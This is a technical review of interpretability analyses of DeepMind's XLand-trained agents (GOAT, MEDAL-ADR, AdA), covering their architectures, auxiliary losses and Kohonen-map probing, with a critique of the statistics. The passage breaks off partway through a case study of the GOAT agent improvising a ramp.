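# Interpretability analyses of generally capable agents trained in open-ended task spaces

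## The agents, their worlds and the methods of analysis

Interpretability is the study of what information a trained neural network's internal numbers carry and which of those numbers affect what it does. Much of this work concerns language models. A smaller part concerns agents, which are networks that act step by step in an environment, and a few of these can attempt a very wide range of tasks. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained three such agents in simulated 3D worlds between 2021 and 2023. A program generated so many worlds and tasks that the agents could be tested on tasks that were not in their training.

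The three agents are the GOAT agent (2021), the MEDAL-ADR agent (2022) and the Adaptive Agent, or AdA (2023). DeepMind's researchers examined the activations of the GOAT and MEDAL-ADR agents, which are the numbers a network computes while it runs. Their findings about AdA come from its behaviour and from retraining it with parts missing.

### Reinforcement learning and memory

All three agents were trained with reinforcement learning. At each step, the agent receives an observation and takes an action, and the environment returns a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's weights so that actions which tended to lead to more reward become more likely.

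An agent's policy assigns a probability to each possible action, given everything observed so far. A value function estimates how much reward is still to come if the agent continues to follow its policy, usually weighting later reward slightly less. Value estimates are used to help training, but analysts can also use them to track how the network's prediction of future reward changes as the agent acts.

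These agents need memory because a single camera image is rarely enough to decide what to do next; the object that matters may be behind a wall. The GOAT and MEDAL-ADR agents use an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network. A recurrent network carries a fixed-length list of numbers, called its recurrent state, from each step to the next and updates it with every new observation. AdA instead uses a Transformer, which stores activations from many past steps separately and, at each new step, computes how much weight to give each of them, an operation known as attention.

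### XLand

XLand is DeepMind's generator of 3D worlds and games. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) built every XLand task from a world, a game and a set of co-players.

The world is the starting state of the simulation. It fixes the layout of floors and ramps and the positions of the players and objects. The objects are cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in black, purple or yellow. The world also gives each player a gadget, which either freezes an object in place for five seconds or removes an object or player for three. A nine-by-nine grid of tiles has more than 10<sup>16</sup> usable layouts. The game consists of one goal for each player, and each player receives only its own. The co-players are whatever policies control the other avatars. A run lasts 900 steps, or two minutes of simulated time.

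Goals are logical formulas. Their building blocks are predicates, relations that are true or false of the world at a given moment: one thing is near another, on a floor, in a player's view or in a player's hand, or the negation of any of these. An option joins several predicates with "and". A goal joins one or more options with "or". One of the examples that Stooke and colleagues give uses four predicates:

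- A: the agent holds a purple sphere
- B: the agent is near a yellow sphere
- C: the agent sees the opponent
- D: the opponent is not holding the yellow sphere

The goal is (A and B) or (B and C and D). With 1 for true and 0 for false, the reward at each step is

reward = max[ min(A, B), min(B, C, D) ]

Suppose the agent stands beside the yellow sphere with empty hands and the opponent is in view, also empty-handed. A is 0, so the first option fails, but B, C and D are all 1, so the agent earns a reward of 1 on every step while this lasts. If the opponent picks up the yellow sphere, D drops to 0 and the reward stops. The agent can earn the reward again by picking up a purple sphere and staying near the yellow one, wherever the opponent carries it.

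The reward is the same whichever option the agent satisfies, so an analyst cannot tell from the score which option the agent was pursuing or whether it switched between options. Stooke and colleagues calculate that three options of three predicates each, drawn from the roughly 200 predicates available, give more than 10<sup>18</sup> different goals. The format also covers familiar games such as hide and seek, in which one player's goal is to see the opponent and the other's is not to be seen.

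### XLand 2.0 and GoalCycle3D

In the original XLand, objects move but never turn into other objects. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli, Behbahani and colleagues, 2023) added production rules, which make this possible. Each rule has a condition and a list of objects to create. For example, a rule might have the condition "the yellow sphere is near the black cube" and a purple cube on its list. Once the sphere and the black cube come within a metre of each other, both vanish and a purple cube appears. If the goal is to hold a purple cube and the world starts without one, the agent has to make it.

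In the training tasks, between one and four rules have to fire in sequence before the objects named in the goal exist. Other rules are dead ends that turn objects, sometimes ones the agent needs, into useless ones, which can make the task impossible to finish. A task may also hide rules in whole or in part, so that the agent has to discover them by trial and error. It can hide everything except that a rule exists, mask a particular object wherever it occurs in the rules, or mask the relation that triggers a rule.

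An AdA task consists of repeated attempts, called trials, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets after each trial, but the agent keeps its memory. The whole series of trials is called an episode, and the agent starts each episode with an empty memory.

XLand 2.0 has simpler goals than its predecessor. Each goal is a single predicate or its negation, with no "and" or "or". AdA therefore does not have to choose between options within a goal, whereas how the GOAT agent makes that choice is central to its analysis. AdA's alternatives come from the rules, which can allow different chains of production to lead to the same object.

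GoalCycle3D is a separate environment that also splits a task into world, game and co-players. Bhoopchand, Brownfield, Collister and colleagues (2022) used it to study imitation in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*. A player has to visit coloured spheres in a set cyclic order, across bumpy ground with obstacles, and its observations do not reveal the order. The first sphere it enters always earns +1. After that, each correct sphere earns +1 and each wrong one earns −1. The player can follow the cycle in either direction, so with *n* spheres a random guess at the order is right with probability 2/(*n*−1)!, or 1/3 for four spheres and 1/12 for five.

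A player can work out the order by trial and error or follow an expert that already knows it. The two directions around the route are equally difficult and equally rewarded, but the expert demonstrates only one. If the agent keeps going in the expert's direction after the expert has gone, that is good evidence that it learned the route from the expert.

### The three agents

The GOAT agent, from July 2021, receives a first-person colour image, readings of the forces involved when it holds an object, and its goal. The image and force readings go into the LSTM. The goal enters after the LSTM, through the goal-attention (GOAT) module that gives the agent its name. Stooke and colleagues built the agent to do well on an unfamiliar task at the first attempt, and tested it on 11,746 tasks kept out of training.

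The MEDAL-ADR agent followed in March 2022. It has no camera. It scans its surroundings with a grid of 14 by 14 simulated laser beams, each of which returns the type of object it hits and the distance, plus the colour if the object is one of the goal spheres. The name is an acronym for the ingredients of its training:

- memory, in the form of an LSTM with 512 units
- an expert co-player
- dropout, meaning that the expert disappears for parts of the episode
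- an attention loss, an extra training target that rewards accurate prediction of where the other player is
- automatic domain randomisation, which widens the range of tasks as the agent improves

The goal was to train an agent that could follow a demonstration by an unfamiliar agent or human and repeat it later in the same episode without help.

AdA appeared in January 2023 and was designed to adapt in context, which means improving from one trial to the next through memory alone, with its weights fixed. It receives a first-person image, its goal, the visible parts of the production rules, information about the object in its hand, its previous action and reward, and the time and number of trials remaining. The version for single-player tasks has 353 million parameters.

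AdA's memory is also far larger than the MEDAL-ADR agent's. In the single-player version, each of six layers stores activations from 300 past steps, with 1,536 numbers for each step. The total is about 2.8 million numbers, compared with 512 units in the MEDAL-ADR agent's LSTM. Searching the LSTM for a single neuron that tracks some fact about the world is manageable, but in AdA the same fact could be stored in many places at once, and those places could change from one step to the next.

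The most important difference in inputs is that AdA receives its previous reward at every step, while the GOAT agent's policy never receives its reward. The GOAT agent's reward shapes its weights during training, and one value estimate, used only to speed up training, takes the previous step's reward as an extra input. Feeding the previous reward to the agent is standard in meta-reinforcement learning, where a network trains across many tasks so that it learns how to learn a new one. Earlier work in that field, which Bauer and colleagues build on, had shown that a network can carry out a learning algorithm in its memory if it receives its rewards as input and keeps that memory between attempts.

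The same finding would therefore mean different things in the two agents. If an analyst can tell from the GOAT agent's activations that it is earning reward, the network must have computed this by comparing what is in view with what the goal requires. In AdA, the activations might just be copying a number supplied with the observation.

### Four kinds of study

A probe is a simple classifier that is trained to predict some property of the situation, such as whether the agent is holding an object, from a network's activations. If it succeeds on data it was not fitted to, the activations carry that information in a form that is easy to extract. The usual score is balanced accuracy, the average of the probe's accuracy on cases where the property is true and its accuracy on cases where it is false. Plain accuracy can be misleading when a property is rare. If the property holds in only 5% of frames,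 a classifier that always predicts "no" is right 95% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%.

Stooke and colleagues used a Kohonen network, a method related to the probe. It fits a map of reference points to the activations without labels, so that similar activations land close together. The analyst then checks whether regions of the map correspond to known properties.

A good score from either method doesn't show that the network uses the information, because activations can encode a lot that has no influence on the next action. The attention loss also pushed the MEDAL-ADR agent's recurrent state to encode the other player's position, and the GOAT agent had an extra training target for the predicates in its goal, so an analyst should expect to find traces of this information.

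An activation intervention directly tests whether the agent uses the information encoded in its activations. The analyst changes some activations while the trained network runs and checks whether the agent's behaviour changes. If overwriting the activations that seem to encode "the goal is the purple sphere" sends the agent to the yellow one, those activations help to steer it. The change in behaviour has to be specific, because a crude edit can push the network into a state it never reaches in normal operation, and an agent that then wanders about may just be broken.

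An ablation removes or replaces one component, trains the agent again and compares the results. It measures how much the component contributes to what training can achieve. It says much less about what the component does inside the original agent, because the retrained network is a different network and may have found another way to solve the tasks. (Interpretability researchers also use "ablation" for switching off units in a network that is already trained. That is an activation intervention.)

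Hand-authored test tasks are tasks that people design to isolate one ability. The DeepMind papers call them "probe tasks", though they are unrelated to interpretability probes. They give clear evidence about what an agent can do, but different internal mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. For example, Bauer and colleagues tested AdA on two tasks with the same layout. In one, the agent has to find a yellow cube on the right, and in the other, a black cube on the left. AdA did worse on the yellow cube when it had few trials, but they could not tell from the scores whether it was biased towards black cubes or towards the left.

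| Agent | Activations examined | Ablations | Hand-authored test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOAT agent (2021) | Yes, with Kohonen networks | Yes | 42 |
| MEDAL-ADR agent (2022) | Yes, down to single neurons | Yes | Yes, with recorded human demonstrations |
| AdA (2023) | None reported | Yes | 58 |

Bauer and colleagues report no probing of AdA's activations in the main text or appendices. They use "hypothesis-driven exploration" to describe how AdA moved and what it tried, and did not look for a hypothesis in its memory.

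Some experiments on these agents resemble activation interventions but change only the agent's ordinary inputs. Stooke and colleagues switched the GOAT agent's goal partway through an episode, and Bauer and colleagues had another agent play AdA's first trial so that AdA's memory would contain a demonstration. These experiments show that behaviour depends on the inputs, but they cannot identify which activations carry the effect.

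DeepMind has since moved to agents built on language models. For *SIMA 2* (2025), its SIMA Team fine-tuned a Gemini model to play commercial video games, then tested it in photorealistic worlds that another model, Genie 3, generated on request. The team judged it by task success, human ratings and standard reasoning benchmarks, all of which measure behaviour. SIMA 2 also writes out its reasoning as it plays, but that text is itself an output, and reading it is not the same as examining the activations that produced it.

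## How the 2021 agent represents its goal and its success

The GOAT agent's policy never receives its reward as an input, yet the final version of the agent earned reward on an average of 585 of the 900 steps in the hand-authored test tasks. It could hardly stay in a rewarding state without some way of telling from its observations that its goal is satisfied. Stooke and colleagues found this information in the agent's activations. How much the finding means depends on their design choices, because they had built the network around the structure of the goals and trained one part of it to judge whether predicates are true.

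### From the camera image to the action

At each step the agent receives a colour image of 72 by 96 pixels, its acceleration, its previous action and three readings from its hand: whether it is holding an object, how far away the object is and how much force it is applying. An image-processing network reduces the image to 256 numbers. An LSTM with two layers of 256 units receives these numbers and the hand readings, but not the goal, and its recurrent state serves as the agent's memory.

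The agent receives the goal separately, as a table with a row for each option and a column for each predicate. An entry is 1 if the option requires the predicate, −1 if it requires the negation and 0 if it doesn't involve the predicate. The goal embedding module turns this table into 256 numbers. It makes a list of numbers for each predicate, adds up the lists within each option and then adds the results across options, with small networks in between. Because the order of addition doesn't matter, "(A and B) or C" and "C or (B and A)" have the same embedding.

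A third component, the predicate predictor, takes the LSTM's output and the embedding of one predicate, and estimates whether that predicate is currently true. It does this for every predicate in the goal.

The GOAT module then combines the memory with the goal. For a goal with two options it runs three times with the same weights, once for the whole goal and once for each option on its own. Each run produces a version of the agent's internal state suited to that goal. From this state, a small network called a value head estimates how much reward the agent would collect if it pursued that goal until time ran out:

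state<sub>i</sub> = attention(LSTM output; predicted predicates, embedding of goal i)

value<sub>i</sub> = value head(state<sub>i</sub>)

Here i = 0 stands for the whole goal and i = 1, 2, … for the options.

The GOAT module attends to parts of the current memory, whereas AdA attends to past steps. The module expands the LSTM's output to 1,024 numbers, arranges them in a 32-by-32 grid and computes a weight for each row. The weights depend on the goal's embedding and the predicted truth values, so the module draws different information from the same memory for different goals.

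The module finally blends the states, giving more weight to those with higher values:

weight<sub>i</sub> = exp(value<sub>i</sub> / 0.1) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(value<sub>j</sub> / 0.1)

The policy chooses the action from a blend of the states for the whole goal and for each of its options. Suppose the goal is (A and B) or (B and C and D), and the value head gives 2.0 for the whole goal, 2.1 for the first option and 1.2 for the second. The blend is 73% the first option's state and 27% the whole goal's state, with almost nothing from the second option. If the first option's value were 2.5, its share would exceed 99%. In their main text, Stooke and colleagues describe a switch that happens if and only if an option's value exceeds that of the whole goal, but with the formula they used, the change is gradual when the values are close.

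The module comes after the LSTM so that the network can evaluate a different goal without replaying everything that has happened so far. If the goal had gone into the LSTM, the agent would have needed a separate copy of the memory for each option, running from the first step. The design also separates the part of the network that depends directly on the goal from the part that cannot.

Much of the agent's handling of goals is therefore built into its architecture. *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained*, a summary and critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that the network has a copy of the GOAT module for each option in an "or" goal, so it did not have to learn what alternatives are. The network also cannot take a goal such as "(A or B) and (C or D)" directly. Someone must first expand it into four options, "(A and C) or (A and D) or (B and C) or ...", but the goals in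 training had at most three.

### The training losses

Reinforcement learning adjusts the network to increase reward. Stooke and colleagues added four auxiliary losses, which are extra quantities that training is meant to reduce, and did not tune the losses' relative weights.

Two of them keep the whole-goal estimate in line with the options. They rest on a simple fact: a perfect player can always earn at least as much from a goal as from any single option in it, since it is free to pursue that option and ignore the rest. The losses are

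(value of the blend − value<sub>0</sub>)² and (blended state − state<sub>0</sub>)²

Training treats the blend as fixed and adjusts only the whole-goal state and value. In the example above, the first option has a higher value than the whole goal, which would never happen with a perfect player's estimates. The losses move the whole-goal state towards the first option's state and raise the whole-goal value. If the first option is in fact the better one to pursue, this also improves the policy, because the agent will act more as though that option were its entire goal.

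The predicate predictor is trained with its own loss. At every training step, the simulator supplies the correct truth value of each predicate in the goal, including those in options the agent is not pursuing, and the loss penalises the predictor's errors. Stooke and colleagues describe this loss as shaping the network's representations without explicitly affecting the policy. The predictions still influence the policy, however, because they help set the attention weights in the GOAT module.

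The truth values of a goal's predicates determine the reward through the max and min formula. If the goal is a single predicate without a negation, the predictor's correct answer at each step equals the reward. Training therefore used information from the simulator to teach part of the network the facts that determine the reward.

The fourth loss involves the second value head, which serves only to speed up training. In the copy of Stooke and colleagues' paper that one of its authors hosts, this head takes the GOAT module's output and the reward from the previous step as inputs. The loss is the squared difference between its estimate and the one the GOAT module makes without the reward, and training adjusts both estimates. This penalises the second head for relying on anything the first cannot reproduce. It also trains the first head to match an estimate that uses the last reward, which is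 easier if the GOAT module's output indicates whether the agent has just been rewarded.

### Fitting a map to the activations

To see what the trained network's activations contained, Stooke and colleagues fitted separate Kohonen networks to the outputs of the LSTM, the goal embedding module and the GOAT module. They report using 30,000 episodes on held-out test tasks in the main text, but 3,000 in the appendix. There they describe sampling 60 random moments from the 900 steps of each episode, for a total of 180,000 states.

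Each Kohonen network has 900 reference points on a grid of 30 by 30, stretched to fill a circle. A reference point has a fixed place on this flat grid. It also has a movable place among the activations, with one coordinate for every number that the module outputs. Fitting goes as follows:

1. Take a recorded set of activations and find the reference point closest to it.
2. Move that point a little closer to the recording.
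3. Move its neighbours on the grid too, by less the further away they are.

The researchers repeated this for 5,000 rounds of 100 recordings each. The paper's formula has a fraction upside down, which would make distant neighbours move more than near ones, but the description in words is clear. Afterwards, neighbouring reference points on the grid represent similar activations, so the circle can serve as a flat map of states with hundreds of dimensions.

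Up to this point the method uses no labels. The researchers then took a property, such as "the agent is holding an object", and coloured the map with it. The colour of reference point i for property p is

c<sub>pi</sub> = (states closest to i in which p is true) / (all states closest to i)

If 200 states lie closest to a reference point and the agent is holding something in 150 of them, the point's colour represents 0.75. The published maps show values near 1 in yellow and those near 0 in blue. A property that the activations encode prominently appears as a yellow region with a clear border, while one they do not encode appears as scattered specks.

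To put a number on this, the researchers turned the map into a classifier. They chose a threshold, and every state whose reference point had a colour at or above the threshold counted as having the property. They scored the result by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)]

True positives (TP) are states with the property that the classifier flags, and false negatives (FN) are those it misses. False positives (FP) are states without the property that the classifier flags, and true negatives (TN) are those it correctly rejects. For each property and module, the researchers kept the threshold that gave the highest score, and they counted the information as present if that score was at least 0.8.

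### What a score of 0.8 means

Stooke and colleagues explain the threshold as an 80% chance of guessing correctly whether a randomly selected state has the property. That is right only if states with and without the property are equally likely to come up. Suppose a property is true in 10% of states, and the classifier catches 90% of the states that have it and correctly rejects 70% of those that do not. Its balanced accuracy is (0.9 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.8, so it passes. Among 1,000 states:

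| | Property true | Property false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 270 | 360 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 630 | 640 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Only 90 of the 360 states the classifier flags (25%) have the property. It is much better at ruling the property out, since 98% of the states it doesn't flag lack it.

The same two rates give a very different result for a common property. If it were true in 65% of states, about 85% of the flagged states would have it. The agent earned reward on 65% of steps in the hand-authored tasks, so being in a rewarding state may well have been common in the recordings too. The researchers do not discuss how common each property was, and without that information a pass at 0.8 does not show how far to trust the map at a given moment.

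They also describe no held-out data for this analysis. The tasks were new to the agent, but the same recorded states were used to set the colours, choose the threshold and calculate the score. This probably inflates the scores for the LSTM and the GOAT module only a little. Each reference point has about 200 states, so a property assigned by coin toss would score around 53%, or somewhat more because moments from the same episode resemble one another.

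The goal embedding is a more serious case. In the paper's equations it depends only on the goal, so it stays the same throughout an episode. The test set has 1,678 pairings of a world with a game, so the agent has at most 1,678 different goals, fewer than two for each of the 900 reference points. Suppose each reference point had two goals, and each goal were labelled "heads" or "tails" by a coin toss. About half of the pairs would have matching labels, and the map would get both right. In the other pairs it would get one right. It would therefore score about 75% on a property that means nothing, which is close to the pass mark.

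A caption in the paper describes the properties that failed to meet the 0.8 cut-off as not represented "in a statistically significant manner", but the researchers describe no significance test. They also do not describe running the analysis on an untrained network with the same architecture. Some of the properties are already in the inputs, so this control would have separated what the agent learned from what any network of this design would show.

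### What the maps contain

| Property | True when | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the episode | the moment falls in roughly the first half | In the LSTM and GOAT module, not the goal embedding |
| Holding an object | the agent has something in its hand | In the LSTM and GOAT module, not the goal embedding |
| High value estimate | the agent's normalised value estimate is above 7.5 | Found |
| Rewarding state | the goal is satisfied | Found |
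| Rewarding state, correctly predicted | the goal is satisfied and the predictor is right about every predicate in the active option | Found |
| All predictions correct | the predictor is right about every predicate in the goal | Not in any module |
| One or several predicates missing | there is no reward, and one predicate has to change, or more than one | In the goal embedding and GOAT module |
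| Number of options | the goal has one option, or more than one | In the goal embedding, not the GOAT module |

The result for holding an object is the least surprising, because one of the agent's inputs is a flag for whether it is holding one, and the LSTM only has to pass this on.

Elapsed time is more interesting because the agent does not receive it as an input. An LSTM can count steps, but the map could also be reflecting differences in behaviour. If the agent usually searches in the first half of an episode and sits in a rewarding state in the second, activations that reflect its behaviour will also separate early from late. Stooke and colleagues infer that elapsed time and holding are probably useful to the policy or the value estimate, because both are still present in the GOAT module's output. This does not follow, because the module's attention mixes the contents of the LSTM, and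 information can pass through it whether or not anything later uses it. Distinguishing the two halves would do little for the value estimate in particular, because training discounted later rewards by 1% per step. At the halfway point, a reward at the very end therefore counts for about 1% of an immediate one.

The number of options shows up in the goal embedding because the embedding is computed from a table with a row for each option. It would probably show up in an untrained network too. The researchers suggest that the GOAT module's output lacks this information because the network has processed it at an earlier stage. A simpler explanation, based on the architecture, is that the output is a blend of states that all have the same format, often dominated by one of them, so nothing in it has to reflect how many there were.

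The result for missing predicates is harder to interpret. On the map of the goal embedding, moments when several predicates must change lie on a small island, surrounded by a large region where one change is enough. The researchers take this as bearing on whether the agent is aware of how far it is from reward. But the number of missing predicates changes as the agent acts, and an embedding that depends only on the goal cannot track it. Such an embedding can reflect how demanding the goal is. A goal with a single predicate is never more than one change from reward, while an option with three predicates often is, so the map could largely separate the two cases just by separating the goals. However, a passage in the appendix compares the embedding to a graph in which each predicate is labelled "with its value". If this means that the predicted truth values also enter the embedding, it could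 track progress after all. The GOAT module's output does change from step to step, and the researchers could still detect the distinction there, but the two cases occupied similar regions.

### Predicates from other options

The only property in the table that failed everywhere requires every prediction to be correct, including those for options that the agent may not be pursuing. The map did pick out rewarding states in which the predictions for the active option were correct. Stooke and colleagues conclude from these two results that the agent has a good but focused understanding of the world, and attends mainly to what matters for its current option.

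This may be true, but the comparison is weak evidence for it, because the failed property concerns the predictor's mistakes rather than the predicates themselves. Suppose an option requires that the opponent is not holding the yellow sphere, and the opponent picks up the sphere behind a wall while the predictor still places it on the floor. To score well on this property, the map would have to separate moments when the predictor is wrong from moments when it is right. If the activations contained that information, training would have pushed the predictor to use it to correct the mistake. Even a network that represents every predicate well could therefore fail this test.

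The property that passed was more likely to pass because it includes "the goal is satisfied" as one of its conditions. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 states, half are rewarding, and a map flags 475 of the 500 rewarding states and 25 of the others. The predictor gets the active option wrong in 200 of the rewarding states, spread evenly over the map. The combined property is then true in 300 states, of which the map flags 285, or 95%. It is false in 700, of which the map correctly rejects 485, or 69%. The balanced accuracy is 82%, which is a pass, even though the predictor was wrong in two fifths of the rewarding states.

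The design also limits where any focus on one option could come from. The LSTM does not receive the goal, so it has no direct way to keep only the facts that matter to one option, and the predicate loss rewarded accuracy on all of them. The selection could happen in the GOAT module or through what the camera shows. An agent carrying a pyramid towards a sphere is not looking at the objects in its other options, so its memory of them goes out of date. Comparing the predictor's accuracy on predicates inside and outside the active option would test the idea directly, but the researchers do not report that comparison.

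Failing to find information on a Kohonen map is weaker evidence that the activations lack it than failing to find it with a probe. The map's layout depends mainly on the largest differences between activations, so information that changes them only slightly may not appear on the map, even where a probe trained to find it would succeed.

### Single Kohonen neurons

Stooke and colleagues call the reference points "Kohonen neurons", and they tested whether the activity of a single one could identify a property. They compared how active a point was when the property was true and when it was false, then assigned each state to whichever case made the point's activity more likely. For four properties, they found a point with a balanced accuracy above 75%: being early in the episode, having a high value estimate, being in a rewarding state and having several predicates missing. They later used these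 four points, on the GOAT module's map, to annotate recordings of the agent at work.

Despite its name, a Kohonen neuron is a location that the analysts' method placed among the module's activations, not a unit of the agent's network. It is defined by a value for every unit in the module. A high score therefore means that the property tends to occur with a particular pattern across many units, not that the agent has a "reward neuron". Researchers could not switch off a Kohonen neuron to test its effect. The neurons that researchers later singled out in the MEDAL-ADR agent, however, are units of the agent itself.

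Each of the four was also the best of 900 candidates, chosen using the same data that it was scored on. Luck could therefore have raised the scores, but with so many recorded states it is unlikely to account for much of a 75% result. The result for the high value estimate calls for more caution, because the value heads compute their estimates directly from the GOAT module's output. That output has to contain the information, so finding it there mainly confirms that the map works.

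### Whether the agent infers its own success

DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), the blog post accompanying the paper, states the main finding strongly: the agents "clearly recognise the reward states of their environment". The basic argument is sound, since the agent had no reward input to copy and its activations also separated rewarding from unrewarding states in games and worlds that were not in its training. DeepMind had excluded from training both the test games and versions of them with the objects' colours swapped, so a memorised list of winning scenes cannot explain the result.

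The Kohonen map was trained without labels, yet rewarding states still clustered in their own region of it. This also supports the finding, because it shows that whatever distinguishes those states is a prominent feature of the activations. A probe trained on enough labelled examples, by contrast, can detect information that makes up only a tiny part of what a network computes.

It is less certain that this feature represents success itself. It might instead reflect that reward is likely from now on, since a goal that is satisfied now will often still be satisfied a second later, and so rewarding states and states with a high value estimate largely coincide. They differ when the agent is a step away from the sphere it needs and has no reward yet, or when it is earning reward but an opponent is about to take the sphere away. The researchers found separate Kohonen neurons for the two properties,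 which suggests that the activations distinguish them to some degree, but they do not report scores for the moments when the two differ. The feature might also reflect the agent's behaviour. An agent that has reached its goal tends to stand still and face the relevant objects, so activations that reflect standing still would also predict reward.

The origin of the ability is clearer, and it makes the finding less remarkable than the blog post suggests. DeepMind trained the network to predict whether each predicate in its goal was true, and the reward follows logically from those predicates. The network was also trained to match a value estimate that used the last reward. Even ordinary reinforcement learning encourages a network to represent success, since an already satisfied goal is often the best sign of reward in the next few steps. Given all three influences, it would have been surprising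 to find no trace of success in the activations.

*How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained* says that the predicate training "feels like cheating" and expresses doubt that it would be possible with a richer language for goals. XLand can supply the correct answers because every goal is a formula over about 200 known relations. For a goal like "tidy the room", there would be no such list to train on. The post also raises the question of how much the agent's learning depends on this extra signal. The paper's ablations do not settle this, because they replace the whole GOAT architecture rather than removing only the predicate loss.

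The results therefore support the claim that the trained agent can judge from its camera and memory whether an unfamiliar goal is satisfied, or at least whether it is receiving reward or is close to receiving it. They do not show that an agent would develop this ability from reward alone. They also do not show whether the agent acts on the judgement, because the map only reads the activations.

The network's design would have allowed a sharper test. An analyst could take one recorded moment, keep the LSTM's output fixed and give the GOAT module two goals in turn, one that the scene satisfies and one that it does not. Because the image, the memory and the agent's recent behaviour would be identical, only the change of goal could explain a move in the module's output from the rewarding region of the map to the unrewarding one. Stooke and colleagues put the module after the LSTM so that the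 network could evaluate different goals from the same memory, but they do not report using the map for this test.

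## Whether the 2021 agent weighs alternatives and pursues the goal it is given

The GOAT agent's activations contain its goal, but they would do so even if the agent never compared ways of reaching the goal or worked towards it, because the goal is an input. Stooke and colleagues examined whether the agent weighs alternatives by looking at the values the network assigned to the options within a goal. They tested whether it pursues the goal by watching what it did in unfamiliar situations, including some in which they changed the goal partway through.

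### The structured goal input

The table the agent receives already separates the goal's options, so the agent does not have to work out how the goal is put together. For each predicate, the table also has codes for the relation and for the colours and shapes of the two things it connects.

In an online forum discussion of the paper, one critic objected that the agent's understanding of goals is easy to overestimate. Describing the agent as following instructions in a language implies that it has learned to connect the words to the parts of the network that act on them, but much of that connection is built into the GOAT agent's architecture. The critic therefore found the agent's ability to switch between options much less impressive, though they saw this as a caution for readers more than a fault in the research.

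One reader replied that the format is less restrictive than it looks, since more complicated goals can be rewritten as lists of options, and the critic conceded this. Another reader pointed out that the rewritten goals repeat the same predicates across options in a regular pattern, which randomly generated training goals would almost never do. In a separate discussion, someone argued that coded predicates are as good as text, because language models also turn words into codes before processing them. That argument addresses vocabulary, but the critic had objected to the grammar, because a language model receives words in a row and has to learn which belong together, whereas the GOAT agent receives them already grouped.

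The agent still had to learn what the predicates look like through its camera and how to make them true. The designers supplied the list of options, and the agent learned to estimate the value of each. The evidence about whether the agent weighs alternatives has to be judged with this in mind.

### Value consistency

The two training losses that keep the whole-goal estimate in line with the options rest on a rule that Stooke and colleagues call value consistency. Let V\* be the most reward that a perfect player could expect, with the world, the co-players and the co-players' goals held fixed. Then

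V\*(whole goal) ≥ max<sub>i</sub> V\*(option i)

A goal with several options can be worth more than the best of those options alone. Suppose the goal is to hold the purple sphere or the yellow sphere, and an opponent picks one at random and keeps it. The agent can then get 800 steps of reward from the other sphere. Each option alone is worth 400 on average, because the opponent takes that sphere half the time, but the whole goal is worth 800.

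A trained network's estimates can break the rule. For example, it might estimate the whole goal's value at 2.0 and the values of its two options at 2.1 and 1.2. If the value of the blended state is 2.08, the consistency loss for the value is (2.08 − 2.00)² = 0.0064. If the estimate for the whole goal had been 2.5 instead, its own state would have made up 98% of the blend, leaving almost nothing to correct.

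The researchers measured how often the trained agent's estimate for the whole goal was at least as high as its estimate for each option. They left out goals with one option, which satisfy this rule automatically. For goals with two or three options, the rule held about 90% of the time. If the estimates had been in random order, it would have held 33% of the time for two options and 25% for three. The researchers do not report how large the violations were, or how an agent trained without the consistency losses would have scored.

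Consistent estimates can still be wrong. A network that valued every whole goal at 5 and every option at 3 would always satisfy the rule, but its estimates would be useless for choosing between options. The 90% figure shows that the agent's estimates mostly fit together in the way training encouraged. Testing whether the agent ranks the options correctly would require comparing its estimates with the reward it earns when it pursues each one.

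The rule also affects where in the network a choice between options can happen. The option estimates affect the agent's actions through the blend, but when the whole-goal estimate is 0.3 above that of the best option, that option's state makes up only about 5% of the blend. The agent then acts almost entirely on the whole-goal state, so any preference for one option must already be present in that state. The separate option values have less direct influence on the agent's actions when it satisfies value consistency by a wider margin.

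### Changing course for a yellow sphere

Stooke and colleagues present three case studies that show the agent's value estimates alongside its behaviour. Each is a single episode, and they do not report how often the agent behaved the same way when they repeated the task.

In the first episode, the goal has three options of one predicate each. One is to put a black pyramid on the orange floor, and another is to put it near a yellow sphere. At the start, the pyramid and the orange floor are in view, but the sphere is behind the agent. The agent's estimate for the whole goal is then closest to its estimate for the orange-floor option. It picks up the pyramid and looks for a way to the floor. About 2.5 seconds in, it sees the sphere. The estimate for the sphere option jumps, the whole-goal estimate rises with it, and the agent takes the pyramid to the sphere instead.

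The researchers describe this as the agent changing its mind, and see it as "hinting at intentional decisions" about which option to satisfy. The estimates fit that account because they are specific to each option and change when the relevant information arrives. But seeing the sphere could have raised the estimate and turned the agent around independently. Training would have led the value head to raise its estimate for any option involving spheres when one is nearby, and led the policy to carry a pyramid towards a nearby sphere when the goal calls for it. The recording would look the same if the policy never used the option's value. The whole-goal estimate also stayed above the options' estimates in this episode, and the explicit switching mechanism matters least when that happens.

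A larger experiment tested the agent's choices but didn't record any values. The agent could put either a purple or a yellow sphere, both equally far away, on the orange floor, while its co-player wanted the yellow sphere on the grey floor. The researchers paired 13 copies of the agent, saved at different points in its training, in every combination for 1,000 episodes each. Copies from later in training more often chose the purple sphere, which avoided a conflict, although this did not necessarily earn them more reward. The agent can't see its co-player's goal, so it would have to infer the conflict from the co-player's movements. A growing preference for purple would produce the same trend when an agent plays against its own copy. The researchers don't describe a version with the colours swapped, which would have separated the two explanations.

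The agent also missed a good alternative in a version of rock-paper-scissors. It scores by holding a sphere whose colour is not beaten by the colour its opponent holds, and the opponent always goes for yellow. An agent from the fourth of DeepMind's five generations picked up a sphere more or less at random. The final agent, from the fifth, noticed the opponent holding the yellow sphere and stole it. Neither agent deliberately went for purple, which beats yellow.

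### An improvised ramp

The second case study has a goal with a single predicate, so the only alternatives are different ways of reaching it. The agent has to get near a purple pyramid on a higher floor with no ramp, a layout that DeepMind's world generator never produced in training. The agent moves around the raised block and starts throwing objects about. After about five seconds, a slab lands with one end resting on the upper floor, and the agent freezes it in place with its gadget. The pyramid comes into view beyond the slab, the agent's value estimate rises sharply, and it walks up to the pyramid.

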